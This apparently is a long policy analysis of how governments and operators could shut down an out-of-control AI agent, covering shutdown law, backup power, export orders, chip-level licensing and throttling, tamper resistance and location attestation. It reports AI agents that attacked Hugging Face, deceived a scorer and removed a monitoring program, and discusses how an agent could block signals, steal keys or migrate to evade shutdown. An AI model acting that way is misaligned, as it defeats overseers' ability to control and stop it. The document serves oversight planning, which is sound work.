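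American officials already rely on data centers' ability to run on backup generators, though for a different purpose. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their own generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October let an electricity distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). In both cases, officials expected the computers to keep working. To stop an AI agent, they would need an order that also covered the generators.

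Cutting grid power may not shut down some new data centers, because they could run on their own supply. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a Utah campus with four gigawatts of gas generators, more than the entire power demand of Austin, Texas. Developers of another complex, in Texas, plan to power it with four nuclear reactors and three gas plants.

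### What American officials can order

Neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut a system down is through the courts, and that cutting power from the grid is at best a weak fallback.

Besides cutting power, officials can order a company to restrict access to its models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

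The order was an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a company that it needs an export license. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

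This case shows that a government can get a model withdrawn in an afternoon if the developer runs it and obeys. It is a poor guide to a loss-of-control emergency for three reasons. First, the order concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic could have kept running them internally, as OpenAI was running its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Second, American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, which another company might be able to do. Third, the order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

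The two sides also disputed the facts. The government's side said someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the government lifted the ban after several weeks. CEPA argues that the order hurt the people defending networks against attack. This case shows that a government can order a shutdown quickly without a clear standard, but it may stop the wrong thing.

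The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a more explicit power to stop AI models. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Representatives from both parties introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in mid-September.

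The bill would resolve much of the uncertainty for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is poorly suited to the cyber agent. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, which the mid-sized deployer probably would not. The developer would be covered but has no control over the agent. A colocation operator that only rents out space would probably fall outside the bill too, so the Secretary might have the power to issue an order but no covered company able to carry it out. The Secretary could widen the definition by rule, and would have to review it every year.

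Another gap is that the bill's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and most of the 2026 break-ins began in tests. Lawyers could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a test, particularly since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, but nobody should have to settle that argument during an attack.

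Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism is only partly fair to the House bill, which requires companies to have a working shutdown capability, but it is right about everything outside those companies' own systems. Even the question of who decides is unsettled. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a shutdown, what it stops and when it is justified.

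### Circuit breakers and deliberate escalation

Some emergencies would move too fast for any official to decide how to respond. RAND's 2025 report by Somani and colleagues proposes a framework for preparing for such emergencies that emphasizes readiness within organizations and coordination between organizations. Gruetzemacher argues that the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

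When control is lost by accident, nothing is working against the people who respond. Many AI systems might react to one another faster than anyone can follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash, until they exhaust an important resource such as money or electricity. The problem ends when someone breaks the connection between them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic safeguards that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safety limit.

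In an adversarial case, the system adapts to whatever people do. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each of which needs approval from a higher level of government. Responders keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If they restore service too early, a copy of the system that survived on a forgotten machine could start running again.

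He sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect only a single facility. An example is cutting power to the building that houses the cyber agent, which would also affect the other businesses there. Class 1 measures restrict whole networks or groups of data centers. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could endanger billions of people. As a rough rule, responders should use a class of measure only when the incident is doing at least as much damage as the measure would.

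Responders may not know at first which kind of case they have, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell. The Hugging Face attack had features of both. The agents' cooperation emerged without anyone planning it, but they then worked hard to deceive the scorer they believed was checking them. A sensible compromise is to have an automatic breaker pause the activity while people decide what to do. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is close to this, and the company says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems.

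False alarms limit how far shutdown can be automated. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It will pause 100 harmless tasks a day, or 36,500 a year, perhaps to catch a single real emergency. That is tolerable if each pause delays one agent by half an hour. If each alarm shut down a data center, the operator would soon disable the automatic breaker. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures.

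He also insists that a breaker must fail safe, meaning that the system should disconnect if someone or something tampers with it. But most steps on the ladder leave the agent running when they fail, such as when an official hesitates, a court takes a week or an operator does not answer the phone.

### The case for putting the switch in the chip

That difference is probably the best argument for a control in the hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each data center chip could be made to stop unless it received a message every minute. Delay would then work against the agent. As long as somebody could withhold the next message, nobody would have to reach the chip, persuade its operator or cut its power.

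A control in the chip would also sit beneath the software that an agent is most likely to compromise. An agent with administrator access to a server can rewrite the server's logs, remove its monitoring program and ignore a shutdown command. OpenAI's agents removed a monitoring program in October. If the chip's own circuits and firmware check for permission, an agent should need more than control of the server's operating system to bypass the check. This assumes that the hardware has no exploitable flaws, and Axios reports that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to defeat them.

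The control is less certain to work on chips nobody can find. Smuggled chips would stop on their own, but the cyber agent, like the billing agent, runs on lawfully rented chips that would keep receiving permission. Officials could stop it without knowing the building's address, but they would need to know which chips or which customer to refuse. Otherwise, they could only let the permissions of a much larger group lapse, and hospitals or banks in that group would lose their AI systems too.

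The chip also would not shorten the time it takes to detect a problem. Suppose permission to run must be renewed every day, detection takes three days, and the courts would take five more to order a shutdown. If officials could refuse a renewal without waiting for the courts, the total time to shutdown would fall from eight days to at most four. That would be fast enough to stop an agent that needed a week to move to other chips, but not one that needed two days, unless officials could also refuse renewals for the chips it moved to.

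The last part of the argument is that a government could get such controls installed because so few companies make the chips. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML's machines reportedly already have remote off-switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

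A concentrated chip supply makes it easier to build a control into new chips, but the control might still not work, and chips already in use would not have it.

### Better laws, drills and agreements

Before redesigning chips, a government could try to fix existing shutdown procedures. It could give one official clear authority to order a shutdown, require data center operators to rehearse it, and sign agreements that name an emergency contact and identify which customer uses which machines. Backup power would not keep a customer's machines running if the operator switched them off from inside the building.

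A proposal in the British Parliament contained most of this. The Labour politician Alex Sobel, with supporters from several parties, put forward an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the UK Parliament, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one, when an AI system had compromised a network and created a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American bill, it is addressed to the people who can reach the machines. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. The High Court could cancel an order or award compensation.

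*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests an exercise in which all advanced AI services are fully shut down for five minutes every six months. The shutdowns would take up about 0.002 percent of the year, although restarting complex systems could take much longer than five minutes. A drill would reveal missing telephone numbers, broken equipment and services that cannot cope without AI, but not whether the procedure works against an agent that resists. It might also teach such an agent what to expect.

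The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report. This is a good objection to treating a national power as a complete defense, but a weak reason not to have one, since the power would still reach an agent attacking British hospitals from a British data center. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a different power, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

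The two approaches would solve different problems.

| Obstacle | Law, drills and agreements | A control in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the agent | Little help | Little help |
| The deployer or operator refuses to act | An enforceable order could overcome this | Officials could bypass both |
| Backup power keeps the site running | The operator can switch off the machines directly | The chips stop anyway |
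| The agent controls the operator's computers | Staff may still be able to disconnect the machines by hand | Helps if the agent cannot also defeat the chip |
| Nobody knows where the agent is running | Little help | Helps if officials know which chips or customer to refuse |
| The agent is running abroad | Depends on the other country | Helps only if the chips there have the control |

Once someone had noticed the cyber agent, clearer law and rehearsed procedures would probably be enough to shut it down. It runs in a building officials can identify, and an operator with a valid order and some practice could switch off the right machines in minutes. Governments could also start introducing these measures at existing data centers. A government that has not yet done so has a weak case that only new chips would work.

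Existing ways of shutting a system down would be much less effective against an agent that had spread to unknown machines or to a country that would not cooperate. The case for chip controls therefore rests mainly on systems that are more evasive than any yet known but still unable to bypass those controls. It is hard to judge from the incidents so far whether that range of systems is wide enough to justify the cost.

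Chip controls would need much of the same legal and practical preparation. Someone would need the authority to refuse permission to a lawful customer and a procedure for deciding when to refuse, perhaps on incomplete evidence. Vermeer warns that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. An official would have different incentives but might be just as reluctant to use the switch again after a false alarm that halted a hospital's computers.

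## How a chip could be made to stop without permission

A usage license for an AI chip would work much like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. A household buys a code that only its own meter will accept, and the meter adds the credit. When the credit runs out, the power goes off without anyone visiting the house or sending a signal. For a chip, the code is a message cryptographically signed by an authorizer, perhaps a national regulator or a group of countries.

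### From a random number to a halt

In Petrie's 2025 design for an off-switch, a small circuit on the chip, called a security block, controls whether part of the chip can work. Renewing permission takes five steps.

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license for that particular nonce.
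3. The block checks the signature with a public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, the amount of work it may still do.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The billing company's rented chips would renew their licenses in the background, and the company's engineer would probably never notice. If the agent slipped out of control on Wednesday and the authorizer refused the next license, the chips would use up their remaining allowance and halt. Even if the agent itself forwarded the nonces to the authorizer, it could not sign the replies.

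The nonce stops an owner from saving one valid license and reusing it. Turning the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so the chip needs a new license to work again.

An off-switch that waited for an "off" signal would be simpler, but Petrie, writing about stolen and smuggled chips, points out that no such signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding or off the internet. An agent that controls the local network could also block the signal. Under a licensing system, blocking messages would also block renewals, so the chip would stop when its current license expired. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

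### A firmware update or thousands of locks

An earlier version of the idea needs no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed putting the license check into the chip's firmware. He roughly estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the system could be running on new and previously sold chips within a year.

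The chip would need to reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, reject older versions that lack the license check, and have some memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 chip has all three security features.

In this version, a license is a small file that identifies the chip, gives a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The chip records the serial number and then accepts only licenses with higher ones. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about eight days at 1,410 MHz, the speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip.

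Keeping that record could make it hard to stop a chip quickly. The safest place for it is a set of fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept only 100 licenses, so each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. In Petrie's later design, the chip instead sends a new random request each time.

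Firmware is also a single point of failure. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, anyone whose chip still accepts that version can keep exploiting the flaw. Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards and then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them.

The 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip. Each block does a small but essential task, such as sending data left or right depending on the data's address. A block without a valid license stops doing that task, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

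The blocks would take up very little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Engineering would be a bigger problem than space, because thousands of extra circuits complicate the chip's layout and a faulty block could stop a lawful customer's work.

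The scheme also relies on nonces never repeating, since a repeated nonce would make an old license valid again. Each nonce has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Petrie assumes that an authorizer might issue 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses over five years, in which case a new nonce would have about a 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> chance of matching an old one. But the factors he lists (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day) give only 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses over that period. His total would require 10,000 blocks per chip.

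The mistake makes no practical difference. Even if every block on a million of the larger chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match with those old licenses would be about one in six million. A faulty or sabotaged random number generator is a more realistic danger. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a counter instead.

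| | Firmware version (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it could cover | New chips and, through an update, some already sold | New designs only |
| Time to deploy | About a year at best | Years, and longer to replace older chips |
| What an attacker must defeat | One check | Thousands of separate checks |
| Repair after a flaw or a stolen key | Install new firmware | Probably replace the chip |

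The last row shows a disadvantage of the stronger design. Petrie wants the authorizer's public key built permanently into the circuit so that nobody can swap it for another, but then it can't be replaced if a thief obtains the matching secret key.

Other designs fall between these two. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical companion to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers changes ranging from new software to custom hardware. The design's two main components are a guarantee processor, which would enforce the rules, and a secure enclosure, which would protect the hardware from interference. The paper finds the same trade-off between security and speed of deployment.

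### How long a stop would take

A license does not stop anything at the moment the authorizer refuses to renew it. The chip keeps working until its allowance runs out, so

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + allowance left

The remaining allowance can be anything up to a full license. The table below assumes the worst case, a full license, and compares two emergencies. In the slow one, people take three days to notice the problem, as AISI did in July, and another day to decide what to do. In the fast one, an alert arrives within 30 minutes and staff decide within another 30.

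| License length | Time to stop, slow emergency | Time to stop, fast emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4 days and 1 hour | 2 hours |
| One day | 5 days | 1 day and 1 hour |
| One week | 11 days | 7 days and 1 hour |

In the slow emergency, replacing weekly licenses with daily ones saves six days, but replacing daily licenses with hourly ones saves less than one. Very short licenses are worth the trouble only if detection and decisions are also fast. If detection takes seven months, as it did for Anthropic's January incident, the length of the license hardly matters.

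Short licenses make lost connections more disruptive, because a chip that can't reach the authorizer stops when its license expires, just as it would if renewal were refused. Suppose a data center with 100,000 chips loses its connection for six hours. Each chip renews its license only when the old one expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly.

| License length | Chips that stop during the outage | Chip-hours lost, out of 600,000 |
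|---|---|---|
| One hour | All | 550,000 |
| One day | 25% | 75,000 |
| One week | About 4% | About 11,000 |

Even the last row understates the problem for a training run that needs all its chips at once. If licenses lasted a week, about 600 of the 100,000 would expire every hour, so the run would stall within seconds of losing the connection. Operators would therefore want to renew early and keep every chip close to a full allowance. A chip with a week's allowance could keep running through a week-long outage, but an uncontrolled agent could also keep using it for a week after the authorizer refused to renew its license.

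The main way to ease this trade-off is to make outages rarer or shorter. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with emergency routes such as satellite links or even a courier carrying a storage device. Mark Nitzberg suggested a message every minute. A chip would then stop far sooner, but a two-minute network fault could halt a whole data center.

How long an allowance lasts depends on how the chip measures it. The 2025 design counts operations, so an agent could make a day's allowance last ten days by running the chip at a tenth of its capacity, though it could not do any more work in total. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, which track time more closely. But owners could stockpile licenses under that design, so Petrie suggests that the authorizer require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

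The calculation also assumes that officials have identified every chip the agent is using, since any they miss will keep getting licenses.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Officials might be more willing to act if they could slow a suspicious system down while they investigated. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that keep running at reduced capacity when their license expires, which could allow this. The American kill switch bill would let officials order throttling instead of a full shutdown, as James reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026).

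In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, proposed circuits that would throttle a chip from the inside. AI chips spend much of their time moving data, so the circuits would restrict memory and leave the calculating parts alone. A language model processes the whole prompt, then generates its reply one token at a time. These phases use memory differently, so a restriction that severely slows one may barely affect the other.

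The researchers tested the idea in a detailed simulation of an A100. They cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level, except the delay, which they made eight times as long. The last column gives the hardware required, counted in flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing | Added flip-flops |
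|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the chip's shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate at which the cache returns data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory inside the processor cores | 63% | 17% | None |

All this would add roughly a million transistors, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions. The circuits also act quickly. A reading task settled at its new speed within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, depending on the method. The paper gives the longest time as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz take 57 microseconds, so the throttle would be nearly a thousand times faster than stated.

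The restrictions slowed six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing far less than they slowed the language model, except for one simulation that relied heavily on the same memory inside the cores. By contrast, switching off some of the cores slowed almost everything.

This selectivity is useful for separating AI from other software, but it doesn't separate a dangerous agent from a harmless one. If a hospital's language model shared a chip with a runaway agent, the throttle would slow both.

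An 80 percent cut in chip speed makes a computing task take five times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the simulated network Zero Energy would have taken about 26 hours instead of a little over five if all the time went into computing on throttled chips, giving defenders about 21 more hours. An agent could make up for the loss if it had access to five times as many chips or moved to chips without the throttle. It could also switch to a smaller model, which Ma and Forzani count as a success for the throttle because the smaller model would be less capable.

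They call the throttle impossible to bypass, but this follows largely from their assumptions. Their attacker may control all the software on the machine but cannot alter the chip's hardware, and the throttle has no connection to software. The simulation measured how much the circuits would slow a model, not whether an attacker could defeat them.

Another weakness of the throttle is that, unlike a license, it acts only when it receives a signal. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI system or a person might try to block a signal from outside the chip. A designer could solve this by combining the two methods. A chip might slow down if an hourly license lapsed and stop only if a weekly one did. Officials could then respond to an uncertain alarm within an hour or so without shutting anything down, and a network fault lasting an afternoon would slow a data center instead of stopping it.

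### Breaking the lock

Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to resist people. The main opponent in the 2025 paper is a secret project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, with $1 billion and expert engineers. A government that holds the chips and does not care who knows it is harder to resist.

An agent on rented chips has no laboratory equipment, and the company that owns the chips probably wants the lock to work. But the agent might find a flaw it can exploit through software, steal the authorizer's keys, or persuade the authorizer that nothing is wrong. Physical protection therefore matters most for smuggled chips and for chips whose owners want to keep an agent running. For the billing agent, the firmware version might be nearly as good as the security blocks, provided the firmware has no flaw the agent can reach.

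**Physical tampering.** The main defense is to make an attacker repeat a delicate operation thousands of times. Petrie would place the security circuits right beside the essential ones, so that a clumsy attempt to remove the lock would break the chip. He would also add detectors that cancel the allowance when they sense interference. Suppose an attacker could disable any one block with 99.9 percent reliability. The chance of disabling all 10,000 on a chip would be

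0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. On average, ten blocks would survive.

Petrie is inconsistent about whether that would be enough. In one passage the attacker must defeat every block, and in another only most of them. If a chip could work around ten small dead spots, the attacker in this example would nearly always succeed. The chip's designer would have to ensure that no useful calculation could avoid the surviving blocks.

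The figure of 1 in 22,000 also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share any mistake in its design, so a single method might defeat them all. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that would resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. The blocks without cryptography would compare parts of a long secret shared with the authorizer. Each license reveals some of the secret, so these blocks would get a new one only once a month. If an attacker defeated all the other blocks, these would still stop the chip, but it could take up to a month.

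**Theft or loss of keys.** Someone with the authorizer's secret keys could issue unlimited licenses without touching a chip. In the firmware version, the manufacturer's signing key also needs protection, because a thief could use it to approve firmware that lacks the license check. If the authorizer lost its keys and had no backup, every chip that depended on them would stop permanently.

Petrie suggests keeping the keys in specialized hardware, storing encrypted backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license. Choosing those parties is both a political and a technical question.

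The number of signatures needed makes the keys harder to protect. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed its own license once a day, the authorizer would have to produce about 116,000 signatures a second. Hourly licenses would require 2.8 million a second. A more efficient design might let one signature cover many blocks, but people still could not review each request. An automated system connected to the outside world would have to sign them.

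This weakens the dead man's switch. The chip would still halt without a new license, but an automated authorizer would probably keep renewing licenses until someone told it to stop. An agent that kept officials from noticing the problem, or interfered with their order to the authorizer, would keep getting licenses. To prevent this, the authorizer would itself have to stop unless people regularly confirmed that it should continue.

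**Supply-chain compromise.** Someone involved in designing or making the chip could add a hidden way around the lock, or a way to use the lock against lawful owners. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. If 1 percent of chips had an unauthorized change that inspectors could recognize, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The comparison would miss any flaw already in the approved design, so the design audit has to catch those.

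A chip's security features may not withstand attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects cryptographic keys, in 2020 despite its high security certification. Hardware security researchers interviewed for the report said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Fixing a weakness can delay a product's release, and if the security features are on the AI chip itself, the whole chip is delayed. The report suggests using separate security hardware instead.

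In 2024, Petrie similarly argued that a manufacturer might care more about keeping costs low and not disrupting customers than about security, so he wanted outsiders to test the firmware. He also suggested rewarding anyone who found flaws and reported them privately.

### What companies have built so far

In January 2024, CNAS proposed a security module for every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date, and that the chip had a current license if the rules required one. If any check failed, the chip would not run, so owners would have to install security fixes. Much of the technology was already in commercial use, for example to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, but companies had not usually designed it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

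CNAS therefore suggested introducing the controls in stages. Firmware updates could add an early form of license to exported chips. Tamper-evident hardware would come next. It shows lasting traces of interference, which is enough where inspectors can visit. Tamper-proof hardware, which resists interference altogether, would come later and reduce the need for inspections.

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading companies could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to 4 years, and that most of the difficulty would be in protecting against tampering. If the companies had started immediately, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. But in July 2026, Ma and Forzani still described hardware mechanisms meant to enforce rules as largely policy proposals, citing Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms.

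Nvidia has since introduced Sentry, a software product that addresses part of the problem. Sentry, which Nvidia (2026) described in October, runs on a separate processor on the only path between an agent and its model. It inspects the traffic between them, examines the memory of the agent's environment, and enforces rules about what the agent may use. Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds and that the agent cannot reach or alter it.

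Sentry could shorten detection and decision, the two parts of the stopping time that a license doesn't change. Its design also follows the advice to keep security hardware separate from the chip that does the AI work. However, Sentry stops agents rather than licensing chips. It would help an operator who had installed it and wanted to stop an agent, but it wouldn't stop someone from running stolen weights on machines without it.

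Another Nvidia product, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the tool. It already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about as many as one of the largest training runs can use. A licensing system would need the same information to match chips to customers, though verifying a chip's location does not stop it from running.

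## How chips could prove what they are being used for

An authorizer who doesn't know what a chip is being used for has no good reason to refuse it a license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests renewing licenses only when auditors have evidence that the chips followed the rules. That evidence could come from the chip itself, from the time its signals take to travel, or from a sensor on its power cable.

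### A signed report from the chip

Remote attestation lets someone far away check what firmware or software a chip is running. A regulator could use it to check the chips that the billing company rents, roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker fuses a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.
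3. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Engineers call this a measurement.
4. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the nonce and the measurement together.
5. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one that approved firmware should produce.

Nvidia's H100 already has the fused keys and signed firmware, as Ansari explains, and Nvidia runs a service that makes the final comparison. The owner can also have software checked by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The report can then include measurements of the programs inside.

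A valid report shows that a genuine chip was running particular firmware when the regulator asked. An inspector may not be able to learn that much from a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial numbers. A replica without the chip's secret key could not have signed a valid report.

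The report shows much less about what the chip is doing. If the billing agent slipped out of control, the chips would send the same firmware measurements as before. Approved firmware can also contain flaws, and the regulator learns nothing about chips it doesn't know about. An attacker with physical access might extract the secret key and forge reports. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes another attack, in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, so that it accepts unauthorized firmware.

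Large AI projects are harder to verify than work on a single chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the sealed environments on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

### Where the chip is

Location is easier to check, because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

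300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is probably even closer. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

O'Gara and colleagues think regulators could deal with slow answers by assuming the worst about any chip that might be in a forbidden place. Answers that arrive faster than expected are more troublesome. To locate a chip precisely, a regulator has to rely on how fast signals usually travel and not just on the speed of light, which makes the estimate easier to fake. If ordinary internet traffic covers 60 km for each millisecond of a round trip, a 10-millisecond answer suggests the chip is within 600 km. But a smuggler with a direct private fiber line could cover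 nearly 100 km per millisecond, so the chip could be almost 1,000 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. It would still have to be within 1,500 km, the limit set by the speed of light.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays can distort the distance estimate. The method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but it can't distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using the chip.

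Location checks are fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype with H100s, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses signal delays and other server data to locate chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A trade group that includes Nvidia called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March, but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)).

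Nvidia has not said when its new requirement for foreign cloud companies takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that declines, according to Voltgrid News. The outlet also reports that the tool's attestation works only on two recent generations of Nvidia chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could load it onto another chip in a permitted place and have that chip answer location checks instead. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware rather than a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but these are weak evidence of how well it would work with millions. If any two chips had a one in 10,000 chance of being indistinguishable, a test with ten chips would almost certainly be perfect, but in a population of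 a million, each chip would be indistinguishable from about 100 others.

Avellar and Grunewald discuss a low-tech alternative, which is to pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby American embassy.

Location checks are much more useful against smugglers than against a runaway agent. They would have found nothing wrong with the chips in the Hugging Face attack, because those chips were where they belonged. If officials already knew which chips an escaped agent was using, location checks could help them find the building that housed those chips.

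### How many chips work together

Training the largest models requires tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Limiting the connections between chips could prevent large training runs while still allowing smaller jobs.

RAND researchers proposed one such limit in 2024, called a fixed set. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. They also discuss an adjustable cap, in which each chip would check the identity of any chip that tried to connect and would accept only up to a number that a regulator could raise or lower. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) favors limits that the exporter can update, because training methods change quickly.

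Fixed sets of chips are hard to maintain because chips break. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 data center chips a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would need more than one replacement a day. Somebody must be able to add replacements to a pod, and an attacker could try to use the same procedure to enlarge it.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a few compromised chips as bridges to pass averaged results between pods that are supposed to be separate. If 100,000 chips were divided into pods of 250, placing one bridge in each pod would require compromising 400 chips. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the limit further, even if no one tampered with a chip.

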